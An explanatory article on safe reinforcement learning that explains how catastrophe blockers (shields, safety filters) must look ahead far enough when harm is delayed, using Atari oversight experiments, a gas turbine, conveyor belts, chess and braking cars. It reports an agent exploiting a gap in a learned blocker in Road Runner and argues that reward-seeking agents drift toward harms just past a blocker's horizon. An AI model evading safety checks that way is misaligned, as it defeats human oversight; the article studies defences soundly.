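# How Far Ahead a Catastrophe Blocker Must Look When Harm Is Delayed

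## What does a catastrophe blocker do, and when does it act too late?

A catastrophe blocker is a component that checks each action a learning agent proposes and replaces those that would lead to disaster before they reach the environment. The idea belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a video game, a road or a power plant. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state, for instance a car's position and speed, and picks an action, such as braking. The environment then passes into a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many steps, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent arrives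 at a policy, a rule for choosing actions that usually aims at the highest expected reward. To get there, it has to try unfamiliar actions to gather information about them.

Some of those trials do damage. An agent with no model of its environment learns to avoid a harmful action only by taking it, or one much like it, and receiving the penalty. That is tolerable in a simulator, but on a real road the agent would have to cause an accident to learn. A blocker lets the agent keep experimenting but stops the most harmful actions before they reach the environment.

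Blockers go by several names. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) called theirs a "shield" and proposed building it automatically from a formal statement of the rules the system must obey. Control engineers use the term "safety filter". *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes it as a check, independent of the policy, that modifies a proposed action only if the action fails. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a blocker can remove the unsafe actions when the agent picks from a short list. If the action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, the blocker can shift the proposed value into the permitted range.

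*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a very simple blocker. An agent moves around a grid where some squares are lava pits with a reward of −200. At each step, an overseer checks whether the agent's proposed move would end in lava. If so, the overseer blocks the move, and the agent stays where it is and receives a penalty at least as bad as the one for falling in. The overseer only has to look one square ahead, because the agent has no momentum and can still step away when it is right beside a pit.

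### Human intervention in three Atari games

Abel and his co-authors used a program as the overseer. Two of them, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans, then worked with William Saunders and Girish Sastry on a version with a human overseer. *Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2017) describes this scheme, called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), which is the usual starting point for work on learned blockers.

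The experiment ran in three phases. In the first, a person watched every frame of an Atari game for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down to give them time to respond. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty instead of its reward. The researchers stored each state and proposed action, labeled by whether the person had stepped in. In the second phase, they paused the game and trained an image classifier on these records to imitate the person's decisions. They set the classifier's threshold to favor blocking because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block. In the third phase, the classifier took the person's place and the game ran at its usual speed for 12 to 24 hours.

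Atari games involve no real harm, so the researchers had to define what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and the blocker replaced every blocked action with "up". In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and the blocker removed the shot but kept the rest of the agent's action. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, and the agent had to choose again when an action was blocked.

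Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL cut the death rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but it was meant to prevent catastrophes entirely.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalties without the blocking, and these never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because an agent that had learned to avoid a mistake stopped gathering experience of it, and then forgot what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability that it would choose the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A blocker must therefore stay in place once the agent seems well behaved. The Pong blocker stopped every catastrophe by agents it had never overseen before, including one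 that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, an early version of the blocker worked well for most of training, but after 16 million frames deaths climbed almost to the level of the unprotected agent. The game has a known loophole in which dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The blocker had stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent found another by running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. That position looked unlike the rest of the game, and the classifier presumably failed to recognise it as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the classifier. The death rate then fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

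So these deaths came from misclassification. On the first level the Road Runner can escape the Coyote just by running away, and a blocker that recognised the danger could have acted in time without looking any further ahead. A follow-up by Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, offers similar evidence. The researchers paired a HIRL-style blocker with an agent that first learned a model of its environment, and tested it in two small grid worlds. This agent had 7 catastrophes in one world and 22 in the other, compared with 54 and 157 for a blocked agent without such a model. The agents still occasionally walked into fire or water that was only one move away. The blocker had learned from only 1,000 steps of human oversight, and the researchers reported that it was not yet fully accurate.

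### Catastrophes that a last-moment correction cannot avert

HIRL needed so little foresight because its designers chose catastrophes that the agent could still avert by changing course just before they happened. Saunders and colleagues called these catastrophes "locally avoidable". A Pong paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up, and a spaceship about to shoot its own barrier can hold its fire.

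Just before the ball goes past in Pong, there is often nothing the paddle can do to save the point, and the mistake that lost it may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues left catastrophes of this sort out of their experiments because the overseer would have to understand the game well enough to spot the fatal move while everything on the screen still looked fine. Preventing a locally avoidable catastrophe takes no skill at the game, since the overseer only has to notice that something bad is imminent and supply an action that averts it. The researchers noted that driving involves both sorts of catastrophe and expected their scheme to be more useful for the locally avoidable ones.

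The zero catastrophes in Pong therefore show that the blocker could keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen, not that it could have prevented lost points. HIRL's classifier did not forecast. It took a screen image and a proposed action and classified the action as catastrophic or safe. It could learn to block early only from labels that did so, and its labels came from a person who stepped in at the last moment. If the catastrophe had been a lost point, a classifier trained on last-moment labels would have intervened when the ball was already out of reach.

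### Unsafe, irrecoverable and safe states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with two cars approaching a pedestrian. The first is so close and moving so fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. The second still has room to slow down. Neither has hit anyone yet, so a check for collisions finds nothing wrong with either car, even though the first can no longer avoid an accident.

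We can therefore divide states into three kinds. In an unsafe state, the catastrophe has happened, as when the car has struck the pedestrian. An irrecoverable state is not yet unsafe, but every course of action from it leads to an unsafe state. The first car is in this state. From a safe state, some course of action avoids unsafe states forever. The second car is in a safe state, but it will soon be in an irrecoverable one if the driver keeps accelerating. The decisive action is the one that moves a system from a safe state to an irrecoverable one. It is the last action worth blocking, because any substitute the blocker offers afterwards also leads to an unsafe state.

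An engineer can usually say which states are unsafe. Saying which are irrecoverable is much harder because it depends on how the system behaves, such as how hard the brakes grip or how quickly a reaction builds up, so Thomas and colleagues do not ask the engineer to do it. Requiring each next state to be free of harm is not enough either. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that a controller may follow this rule at every step and still reach a state where no available action satisfies it.

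The same division appears, under other names, in earlier work on industrial plants. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, called irrecoverable states "supercritical". They also had a separate word, "critical", for a state that is still recoverable but offers at least one action that would end that or do the damage outright. Their test case was a simplified gas turbine. More fuel means more power, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming can damage the machine. The agent can raise the fuel level by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone. If $f$ is the new fuel level and $h$ the humming so far, the new humming is

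$$h' = \max(2fh,\ f/5)$$

and the reward is

$$r = 4f^2 - \left(\frac{h' - f/5}{5}\right)^2.$$

A reward below −1 counts as damage. Whenever the fuel level is above 0.5, any appreciable humming grows at every step, even while the agent is cutting the fuel.

Suppose the turbine starts at a fuel level of 0.5 with humming of 0.1, and the agent keeps adding fuel because each increase brings more reward than the last. The equations give the following run, in which the agent raises the fuel level eight times and then cuts it as fast as it can.

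| Action | Fuel | Humming | Reward | Kind of state reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh increase | 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.86 | safe |
| Eighth increase | 0.90 | 1.76 | 3.14 | irrecoverable |
| First cut | 0.85 | 3.00 | 2.57 | irrecoverable |
| Second cut | 0.80 | 4.80 | 1.70 | irrecoverable |
| Third cut | 0.75 | 7.20 | 0.26 | irrecoverable |
| Fourth cut | 0.70 | 10.08 | −1.99 | unsafe |

The eighth increase earns the highest reward of the whole run, but it also makes damage to the turbine unavoidable. Had the agent started cutting one step sooner, the humming would have peaked at about 5.7 and died away without damage. After the eighth increase, the damage comes within four more steps whatever the agent does.

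A blocker that checks only the next state would allow this agent's eighth increase, since a reward of 3.14 is far from the damage threshold, and it would also allow the first three cuts. It would first detect the danger after the third cut, when all three available actions lead to damage and it has no safe action to substitute. Even a perfect model of the turbine would not change this outcome.

A blocker can avoid acting too late by blocking more actions. The software described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something like this in a grid world where the agent can slip. It keeps the agent a minimum distance from the lava, set according to how much risk the user allows. A turbine blocker could likewise forbid any fuel level above 0.5. But *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that a badly designed shield can make an agent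 too conservative, because the agent never experiences parts of the state space. In the turbine the loss is modest. With fuel capped at 0.5, the agent's reward is at most 1.0 per step, while Hans and colleagues report an average of 1.166 for the optimal policy. To allow the seventh increase but stop the eighth, a blocker has to trace an action's consequences all the way to the harm. The number of future steps it examines is its lookahead horizon.

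## What determines how many steps ahead a blocker must look?

To catch the turbine's eighth fuel increase, a blocker must look five steps ahead. The increase itself takes one step, and the damage follows within four more, even if the agent cuts the fuel as fast as it can. Four steps is the longest that any sequence of actions can delay the damage from that state, so the number depends on the turbine and would not change with a cleverer agent or a faster computer. Every irrecoverable state has a maximum delay like this, and the largest of them determines how far ahead a blocker must look.

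Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, call a state $k$-irrecoverable if the system is certain to enter an unsafe state within $k$ steps, whatever actions the agent takes. A 4-irrecoverable state is also 5-irrecoverable, since harm within four steps is also harm within five, so they give each irrecoverable state $x$ the smallest number that fits, $k_x$. The longest doomed time, $H^*$, is the largest of these numbers:

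$$H^* = \max_{x \text{ irrecoverable}} k_x$$

Because $H^*$ is a worst case over all irrecoverable states, one run of the turbine is not enough to determine it. A state with the same fuel level of 0.90 but humming of 0.75 instead of 1.76 is also irrecoverable, and by the turbine's equations the damage occurs only on the eighth cut. A blocker with a horizon of five would stop the fatal increase in the earlier run but allow an increase that led to this state.

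### Working backward from the harm

There is a mechanical way to find $H^*$. Start with the set of unsafe states, $D_0$. In each round, add every state whose available actions all lead into the set:

$$D_{i+1} = D_i \cup \{s : \text{every action in } s \text{ leads into } D_i\}$$

The set of unsafe states grows in rounds until a round adds nothing. The first round adds the states from which harm is one step away whatever the agent does, the second adds those from which the agent can delay harm until the second step but no longer, and so on. $H^*$ is the number of rounds that add at least one state. Any state still outside the set is safe, because the agent has at least one action there that keeps it outside the set.

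*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the problem using a robot that can see two squares ahead. The robot can avoid a nearby vat of acid, but it can't see far enough to discover that a conveyor belt leads unavoidably to a second vat. Suppose the belt is five squares long, moves the robot one square per step and has sides too high to climb. The first round adds the last square of the belt, and the fifth round adds the first square. The sixth round reaches the floor beside the belt but adds nothing, because the robot can still walk away from there, so $H^*$ is 5.

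Control engineers usually do this calculation by shrinking a set of allowed states. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) traces this version to the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. It starts with $R_0$, all states that are not unsafe, and in each round keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the current set. After $i$ rounds, $R_i$ contains exactly the states from which the system can stay out of harm for $i$ steps. If two successive rounds give the same set, the calculation is finished, and the system can stay out of harm forever from any state in that set. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) uses the term "determination index" for the smallest number of rounds that produces the final set. The paper treats systems in which nobody chooses actions, but the index counts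 the same thing as $H^*$.

In most real settings, the environment also affects the next state. Rungger and Tabuada model this as a disturbance, which can be any member of a fixed set and is added after the agent chooses its action. A state then counts as safe only if the agent has an action that works against every possible disturbance. Each round of the backward calculation adds a state to the irrecoverable set if, for every action the agent could take, at least one disturbance leads into that set. "Irrecoverable" now means that disturbances can bring about the harm whatever the agent does, even if they may not do so in practice.

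Accounting for disturbances from the environment can only add irrecoverable states, but it may raise or lower $H^*$. A disturbance can lower $H^*$ by making an unavoidable harm happen sooner. It can also raise $H^*$ by making a safe state irrecoverable, if harm takes longer to arrive from that state than from any that was already irrecoverable. For example, if a bystander can shove the robot onto the belt from the square beside it, whatever the robot does there, that square becomes irrecoverable and $H^*$ rises from 5 to 6.

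### Why judging an action takes one step more

$H^*$ is measured from the moment the system enters an irrecoverable state. A blocker must act one step earlier, when the agent proposes the action that would lead there. It should therefore permit an action only if at least one sequence of $H^*+1$ actions, starting with the proposed one, avoids unsafe states.

A blocker should block an action only when every continuation ends badly. Nearly every action in a car has some continuation that ends in a crash, so a blocker that rejected all such actions would prevent the car from being driven at all.

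With a perfect model of the system, this test makes no mistakes. If the proposed action leads to an irrecoverable state, harm follows within $H^*$ further steps whatever the later actions are, so every sequence of $H^*+1$ actions starting with it ends in harm and the blocker stops it. If the action leads to a safe state, some sequence starting with it avoids harm forever, so the first $H^*+1$ actions of that sequence pass the test and the blocker allows the action. Looking further ahead would not change any decision. For the robot beside the belt, the required horizon is six steps, because after five the robot is on the last square of the belt and still unharmed.

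The test also guarantees that if the system starts in a safe state, the blocker will always have an action it can permit. Each permitted action leads to a safe state, which by definition has at least one action that leads to another safe state, and that action will also pass the test. The same argument holds when the environment also moves, except that the blocker must look for a way of responding to each disturbance as it comes instead of a fixed sequence of actions.

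Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial on controllers that repeatedly plan a fixed number of steps ahead, defines it to mean that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The tutorial ensures this by requiring each plan to end in an invariant set, rather than by choosing a long enough horizon.

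A horizon chosen without regard to $H^*$ does not have this guarantee. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a blocker that permits an action if some way of continuing keeps the chance of harm over the next $h$ steps below a set limit. The agent may still reach a state where the blocker permits no action.

### Delayed harm is not the same as unavoidable harm

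The action that sets a harm in motion is not always the decisive action, and the two can be many steps apart. Suppose that in each of three plants, an agent starts a timer that will open a valve and flood the plant 100 steps later. The plants differ only in how long the timer's off switch works.

| Off switch works | Decisive action | $H^*$ | Horizon needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last step | none before the final one | 0 | 1 |
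| For the first 60 steps | failing to press it at step 60 | 39 | 40 |
| Never | starting the timer | 99 | 100 |

The first plant has no irrecoverable states. The flood comes 100 steps after its cause, but it is still locally avoidable, like the Pong paddle's entry into the forbidden zone. The blocker can let the agent start the timer, wait 99 steps, and then press the switch. In the second plant, the blocker must press the switch at step 60, when the flood is still 40 steps away. In the third, it must stop the agent from starting the timer at all.

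The delay between cause and harm is 100 steps in all three plants, but the number of steps the blocker must look ahead ranges from 1 to 100. We can conclude from the delay alone that 100 steps are enough, but not whether fewer would be.

These figures assume that the blocker can press the switch. If it can only replace an action with "do nothing", the timer keeps running and the blocker needs a horizon of 100 steps in every plant. The figures also assume that the switch keeps working. If the agent can smash it at step 10, that is a decisive action 90 steps before the flood, and a horizon of 1 is no longer enough even in the first plant. A calculation of $H^*$ therefore has to include anything the agent could do to its own means of preventing the catastrophe.

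The horizon is counted in steps, so it also depends on how long each step lasts. If the blocker in the second plant checked twice as often, it would have to look 80 steps ahead to cover the same amount of time.

### How large the number can get

In a system with finitely many states and no randomness, $H^*$ cannot exceed the number of irrecoverable states, because each round of the backward calculation adds at least one such state until the calculation stops. The limit also follows from the fact that an agent putting off an unavoidable harm never passes through the same state twice. If it could return to a state, it could repeat the same loop forever and avoid the harm.

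This limit is often too high to be useful. For example, a countdown that nobody can stop, stored in 20 binary digits with harm at zero, can start as high as 1,048,575. Every value above zero is an irrecoverable state, and from the highest one the harm takes all 1,048,575 steps to arrive, or about 29 hours at ten steps per second. Each extra binary digit roughly doubles the number of steps, so a system with a very short description can have an enormous $H^*$. With 30 digits, it can be more than a billion steps.

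Researchers who verify computer chips and programs face a similar question. In bounded model checking, a program searches a finite model of a system for a run of at most $k$ steps that breaks some rule. If it finds none, it raises $k$ and searches again. In *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues study the completeness threshold, a value of $k$ for which finding no such run proves that no run of any length breaks the rule. Finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as checking the rule itself, so they look for upper bounds based on the model's structure.

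Which estimate applies depends on the rule. If the system must never reach a bad state, the threshold is at most the model's diameter, the longest of all the shortest paths between two reachable states. A search that deep would find any reachable bad state by its shortest route. If some event must eventually happen, a violation is a run that avoids the event forever, and in a finite model such a run must revisit a state. The threshold is then the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that visits no state twice.

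A blocker must determine whether harm will eventually become unavoidable from a given state, which is a question of the second sort. $H^*$ is therefore more fairly compared with the recurrence diameter, which can be much larger than the diameter. In a model of five states, each linked directly to all the others, the diameter is 1, but the longest path that repeats no state has four steps.

Finding the longest such path is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly for every large model. The backward calculation avoids this difficulty because there are no loops among irrecoverable states. It also handles each state only a limited number of times, whereas a search forward from the present can reach the same state by many routes. Clarke and colleagues describe a chain of $n$ forks, each of which rejoins before the next, with $2^n$ routes through it. But working backward through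 every state is impractical if there are too many states to list.

Clarke and colleagues show that the completeness threshold can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. In hardware, counters are the leading cause of very long paths without a repeated state, so the countdown example has some basis in practice. They also cite an earlier study in which about 25% of the components examined had a diameter below 20, but the diameter is a poor guide to the longer paths that matter for $H^*$. More than a decade after the invention of bounded model checking, Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell, in *On the magnitude of completeness thresholds in bounded model checking*, still described the search for small thresholds as an active area of research.

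Engineers mostly use bounded model checking to find faults, not to prove that there are none. Similarly, a blocker with a horizon shorter than $H^*+1$ can find dangers, but finding none does not establish that an action is safe.

### Systems with no longest doomed time

When a state can vary continuously, like a position or a temperature, $H^*$ may not exist. Take a system whose state is a single number $x$ that follows the rule

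$$x' = 2x + u,$$

where the agent chooses $u$ between −1 and 1, and $x$ is unsafe above 10 or below −10. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the agent can choose $u = -x$ and keep $x$ where it is forever. If $x$ is above 1, the best the agent can do is choose $u = -1$. Then $x' - 1 = 2(x - 1)$, so the excess over 1 doubles at every step.

Harm comes when the excess passes 9. The excess doubles at each step, so an excess of 1 takes 4 steps to cause harm, an excess of 0.01 takes 10, and an excess of one millionth takes 24. Halving the excess always adds one step. Since the excess can be arbitrarily small, no finite horizon is long enough to show that every $x$ above 1 is irrecoverable.

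The calculation never ends when it is run backward. The states from which the agent can avoid harm for $i$ steps are those no further from zero than $1 + 9/2^i$. This bound falls from 10 to 5.5, then to 3.25 and 2.125, and approaches 1 without reaching it. Rungger and Tabuada report that the same happens in one of the most popular settings in control theory, a linear system with no disturbance and flat-sided limits on both states and actions. The intermediate sets are of little use for safety, because in general no rule for choosing actions will keep the system inside them. *Stable MPC with maximal terminal sets and quadratic terminal costs* (2024) also notes that the calculation may not terminate, although it does under known conditions.

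Thomas and colleagues rule out such systems by assuming that some $H^*$ exists. They acknowledge that this excludes states that lead inevitably to harm but take arbitrarily long to get there. Tan and colleagues make the same assumption, because without it safe control would require perfect knowledge of the system's behavior over arbitrarily long periods. They expect it to hold when the controls are reasonably strong and the unsafe states are sensibly chosen. The doubling system suggests some caution about that, because it has a one-line rule and a simple limit, yet a disturbance that grows by itself and a control of limited strength are enough to break the assumption. Luo and Ma (2022), two of the three researchers behind the original assumption, do without it in *Learning Barrier Certificates*. They define irrecoverable states with no time limit and call them a major challenge for safe reinforcement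 learning.

How much the missing $H^*$ matters in practice depends on how fast the excess grows. It doesn't matter much in the doubling system, because a standard 64-bit floating-point number just above 1 cannot represent an excess smaller than about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, and even an excess that small becomes unsafe in only 56 steps. If the excess grew by 1% per step, going from 0.01 to beyond 9 would take 684 steps. The countdown has an $H^*$ but needs a far longer horizon than either.

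A small safety margin can also make the calculation stop. One of Rungger and Tabuada's two methods assumes that each step might push the system slightly further than it really can. With an imagined push of up to 0.01 in the doubling system, the calculation stops after ten rounds and returns the states between about −0.9988 and 0.9988. The agent can stay inside that range forever, but the blocker now unnecessarily rules out thin strips of safe states near 1 and −1.

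### What a shorter horizon lets through

A blocker with horizon $H$ stops a decisive action if the harm comes within $H$ steps, counting the action itself, and permits it if the harm comes later. On the conveyor belt, a blocker with a horizon of three permits the robot's step onto the belt and detects the danger only when the robot is on the third square. By then it has no safe action to substitute, as with the turbine.

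Chess programs of the 1970s had the same weakness. They searched a few plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and then scored the position they reached. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), Berliner called the resulting errors the "horizon effect". His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), explains that such a program cannot take into account anything its final scoring does not detect.

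In one of Berliner's examples, a program plays White with a search of three plies. A pawn is attacking White's bishop, and if the bishop retreats, another pawn move will trap it. The program's search finds an alternative in which White first pushes a pawn to threaten a knight. Black's best reply is to take that pawn, and then the bishop retreats. The search ends there, before the move that traps the bishop, so the program scores the bishop as saved. But White has given away a pawn and will still lose the bishop. On its next turn, the program is likely to give up a rook for a bishop for the same reason. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

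Some programmers had tried extending the most promising line by two plies, which exposes threats that take one move to carry out but not longer ones. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon could not deal with the problem adequately. For a blocker, it can when $H^*$ exists and is small enough to reach, because looking $H^*+1$ steps ahead detects every decisive action. The chess programs could not look nearly far enough ahead to reach the end of the game. In the doubling system, Berliner's objection holds at every depth, because each extra step only halves the strip of doomed states that the blocker mistakes for safe.

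A short horizon can also make a blocker favor delay for its own sake. Suppose the system is already in an irrecoverable state, and one action leads to harm in three steps while another does so in six. A blocker that looks four steps ahead rejects the first and permits the second. The delay is helpful if someone outside the system might step in during the extra time. But the blocker does not compare the two harms, and the later one may be worse.

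### When reward draws an agent past the horizon

A blocker with a short horizon stops high-reward actions that soon cause harm but allows those that cause harm later. An agent that maximizes reward will tend to learn these delayed-harm actions if they earn more reward than the safe alternatives, even if it has no intention of evading the blocker. The Road Runner agent, for example, found the gap in HIRL's classifier just by pursuing points.

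Whether a delayed harm pays depends on how the agent weighs the future. Most reinforcement learning agents multiply a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Tan and colleagues consider a task that pays 1 for every step without harm and ends when harm occurs. A safe state is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a state in which the agent can put off harm for $k$ steps at most is worth

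$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that enters an irrecoverable state $k$ steps before the harm loses $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ in value, so the loss shrinks as the harm moves further away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Thomas and colleagues use, a safe state is worth 100. The agent loses about 90 if the harm is 10 steps away, about 37 if it is 100 steps away, and less than 1 if it is 500 steps away.

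So if a decisive action brings an extra reward of 1, this agent will refuse it when the harm is less than about 460 steps away and take it when the harm is further off. If the harm falls just past a blocker's 10-step horizon, the agent will still refuse the action because it cares about future reward, and only an extra reward of about 90 would make it accept. This protection weakens for harms hundreds of steps away, unless the penalty for harm grows to match, as it does in Thomas and colleagues' method.

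All this assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead. An agent that has not yet learned where an action leads may take it to find out, whether or not it increases reward. If every training run ends after 200 steps and the harm takes 300 to arrive, the agent never experiences the loss and has no reason to avoid the harm. It also has no reason to avoid harm that falls on someone else and does not affect its reward. Entering the irrecoverable state then does not reduce the agent's reward, however near or far the harm is, so the smallest extra reward is enough to make it choose an action whose harm arrives one step beyond the blocker's horizon.

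## How do speed and inertia lengthen the required horizon?

On the conveyor belt, finding $H^*$ was a matter of counting squares. For a machine with momentum, $H^*$ depends on how long the machine takes to stop. Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall at speed $v$, and its brakes can reduce that speed by at most $a$ every second. Suppose also that the brakes work the instant the blocker calls for them, since any reaction delay only adds to the figures below. After $t$ seconds of full braking the car's speed is $v - at$, so it stops after

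$$t_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v}{a}.$$

The speed falls evenly from $v$ to zero, so the average speed is $v/2$ and the car covers

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v}{2} \cdot \frac{v}{a} = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car closer to the wall than its stopping distance is in an irrecoverable state. If it is only slightly too close, it brakes for nearly the whole stopping time and reaches the wall barely moving. No car in an irrecoverable state can take longer than this to hit the wall, because after $v/a$ seconds of braking it would have stopped. $H^*$ is therefore the stopping time from the car's top speed, counted in steps.

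The table gives the results for four cars, with steps of 0.1 seconds.

| Speed | Braking | Stopping time | Steps | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 6 m/s² | 5 s | 50 | 75 m |
| 15 m/s | 6 m/s² | 2.5 s | 25 | 18.75 m |
| 30 m/s | 3 m/s² | 10 s | 100 | 150 m |
| 15 m/s | 3 m/s² | 5 s | 50 | 37.5 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the stopping time but quadruples the stopping distance, because a faster car takes longer to stop and covers more ground each second. Braking half as hard doubles both. A designer who doubles a robot's top speed therefore needs a blocker that looks twice as many steps ahead, with sensors that reach four times as far. As with the robot beside the belt, the blocker needs one more step than the table shows to judge the action that brings the car too close.

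Mass comes in through Newton's second law, $a = F/m$, where $F$ is the braking force and $m$ the mass. Substituting this gives

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \frac{mv}{F}, \qquad d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{mv^2}{2F}.$$

If a machine's braking force is fixed, as in a spacecraft that slows itself with a thruster, doubling its mass doubles both its stopping time and its stopping distance. The increase is smaller for a loaded car with strong enough brakes, because the extra weight also presses the tires harder against the road and improves their grip.

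A horizon somewhat shorter than the stopping time matters less here than on the conveyor belt, because a braking car covers most of its stopping distance early on. If the blocker looks ahead for a fraction $f$ of the stopping time, it misses only the last $(1-f)^2$ of the stopping distance. With a horizon of 2.5 seconds instead of 5, the blocker makes the 30 m/s car brake about 56 m from the wall instead of 75 m, and the car hits the wall at about 15 m/s. With a horizon of 4 seconds, the car brakes 72 m away and hits the wall at about 6 m/s. Both blockers fail if any contact counts as a catastrophe, but the crashes are much milder than one at full speed.

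### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists such as Fraichard (2007, *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*) call the irrecoverable states of a moving machine inevitable collision states. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle traveling at 100 km/h toward a large wall 2 m away. Braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle would need 64 m to stop, but it would hit the wall in less than a tenth of a second.

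LaValle shows that the region of states from which a robot cannot avoid hitting a wall grows with the robot's speed. At a standstill, the region is just the wall. At speed $v$, it also includes a strip in front of the wall as long as the stopping distance. There is no strip behind the wall, because a robot that is past the wall and moving away will not hit it at any speed.

At low speeds the strip is so thin that a robot can ignore its own dynamics, as Fraichard notes. If a machine can stop within a single step, a collision with a fixed obstacle is locally avoidable, and a last-moment correction like HIRL's is enough. With braking of 6 m/s² and steps of 0.1 seconds, the stopping formula puts the limit at roughly 0.6 m/s, which is slower than walking pace.

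Some machines cannot stop. LaValle imagines a small airplane flying into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Once inside, it may have no way to avoid a collision. If so, the region includes every state inside the cave and every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid entering. The limit on $H^*$ is then how long the plane can keep flying through the corridors before it hits something, rather than a stopping time.

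### Swerving

A car facing a wide wall can only brake, but a car facing a small obstacle can also go around it. Suppose it has to move a distance $w$ sideways and can accelerate sideways at $a$. That takes

$$t_{\text{swerve}} = \sqrt{\frac{2w}{a}},$$

which does not depend on the car's forward speed. With $w = 3$ m and $a = 6$ m/s², a swerve takes one second. At 30 m/s, the car needs 30 m to swerve but 75 m to stop, so the region of inevitable collision in front of the obstacle is less than half as long as it would be in front of a wall. Below 12 m/s, braking takes less room than swerving.

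Swerving also changes the worst-case speed. If the car can brake or swerve but not both at once, a doomed car at 30 m/s can delay the collision by at most about 1.1 seconds. The longest delay, 2 seconds, now occurs at 12 m/s, so $H^*$ falls from 50 steps to 20. These figures hold if the space beside the obstacle is free and the car has room to straighten out afterward.

Chen et al. (2023), in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios*, simulated a car traveling at 25 m/s, 26 m behind another car moving at 16.7 m/s. By their calculation, safe braking needed 42.3 m, so the system steered around the car in front and avoided the collision. The 42.3 m presumably allows for the car in front braking hard. If that car had kept its speed, braking at 6 m/s² would have matched the two speeds after closing about 6 m of the gap. A blocker that could only brake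 would have counted this state as irrecoverable, although the car could still avoid the collision by steering.

### Obstacles that move

If an object is moving toward a robot, stopping may not be enough. Fraichard considers a robot on a straight line with an object approaching at speed $v_b$. To avoid being hit, the robot has to brake and then reverse until it is backing away as fast as the object approaches. This takes $(v+v_b)/a$ seconds, and the distance between them at the start must be at least

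$$\frac{(v+v_b)^2}{2a}.$$

A robot that moves at 1 m/s and can change its speed by 0.5 m/s every second needs 2 seconds and 1 m to stop in front of a wall. If a cart is rolling toward the robot at 1 m/s, the robot needs 4 seconds and an initial gap of 4 m to avoid a collision, because it must stop and then back away as fast as the cart is moving.

The formula only works if the robot can reverse as fast as the object approaches. Suppose the cart rolls at 1.1 m/s down a long corridor with no side doors, and the robot can reverse at 1 m/s at most. The gap closes by 0.1 m every second, so a collision is already inevitable whether the cart is 100 m away and reaches the robot after about 1,000 seconds, or a kilometer away and reaches it after about 10,000. Fraichard concludes that, in general, no fixed horizon can guarantee safety among moving objects, and argues that a robot should reason over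 unlimited time, or at least until it reaches a goal where it will be safe. In a static environment, he accepts a horizon equal to the stopping time.

Fraichard applied this standard to robots that had already worked among crowds. Rackham, a guide in a Toulouse museum, treated moving people as stationary. The guides Minerva, Rhino and Robox did the same, but chose only speeds from which they could stop before hitting an object. MAid, an automated wheelchair, accounted for people's movement but ignored any collision beyond a fixed time limit. None of these methods could guarantee safety, yet the robots had run for long periods without notable collisions. Fraichard conjectured that this was because people had been avoiding the robots. If he was right, a good safety record in a crowd is weak evidence of the robot's own foresight.

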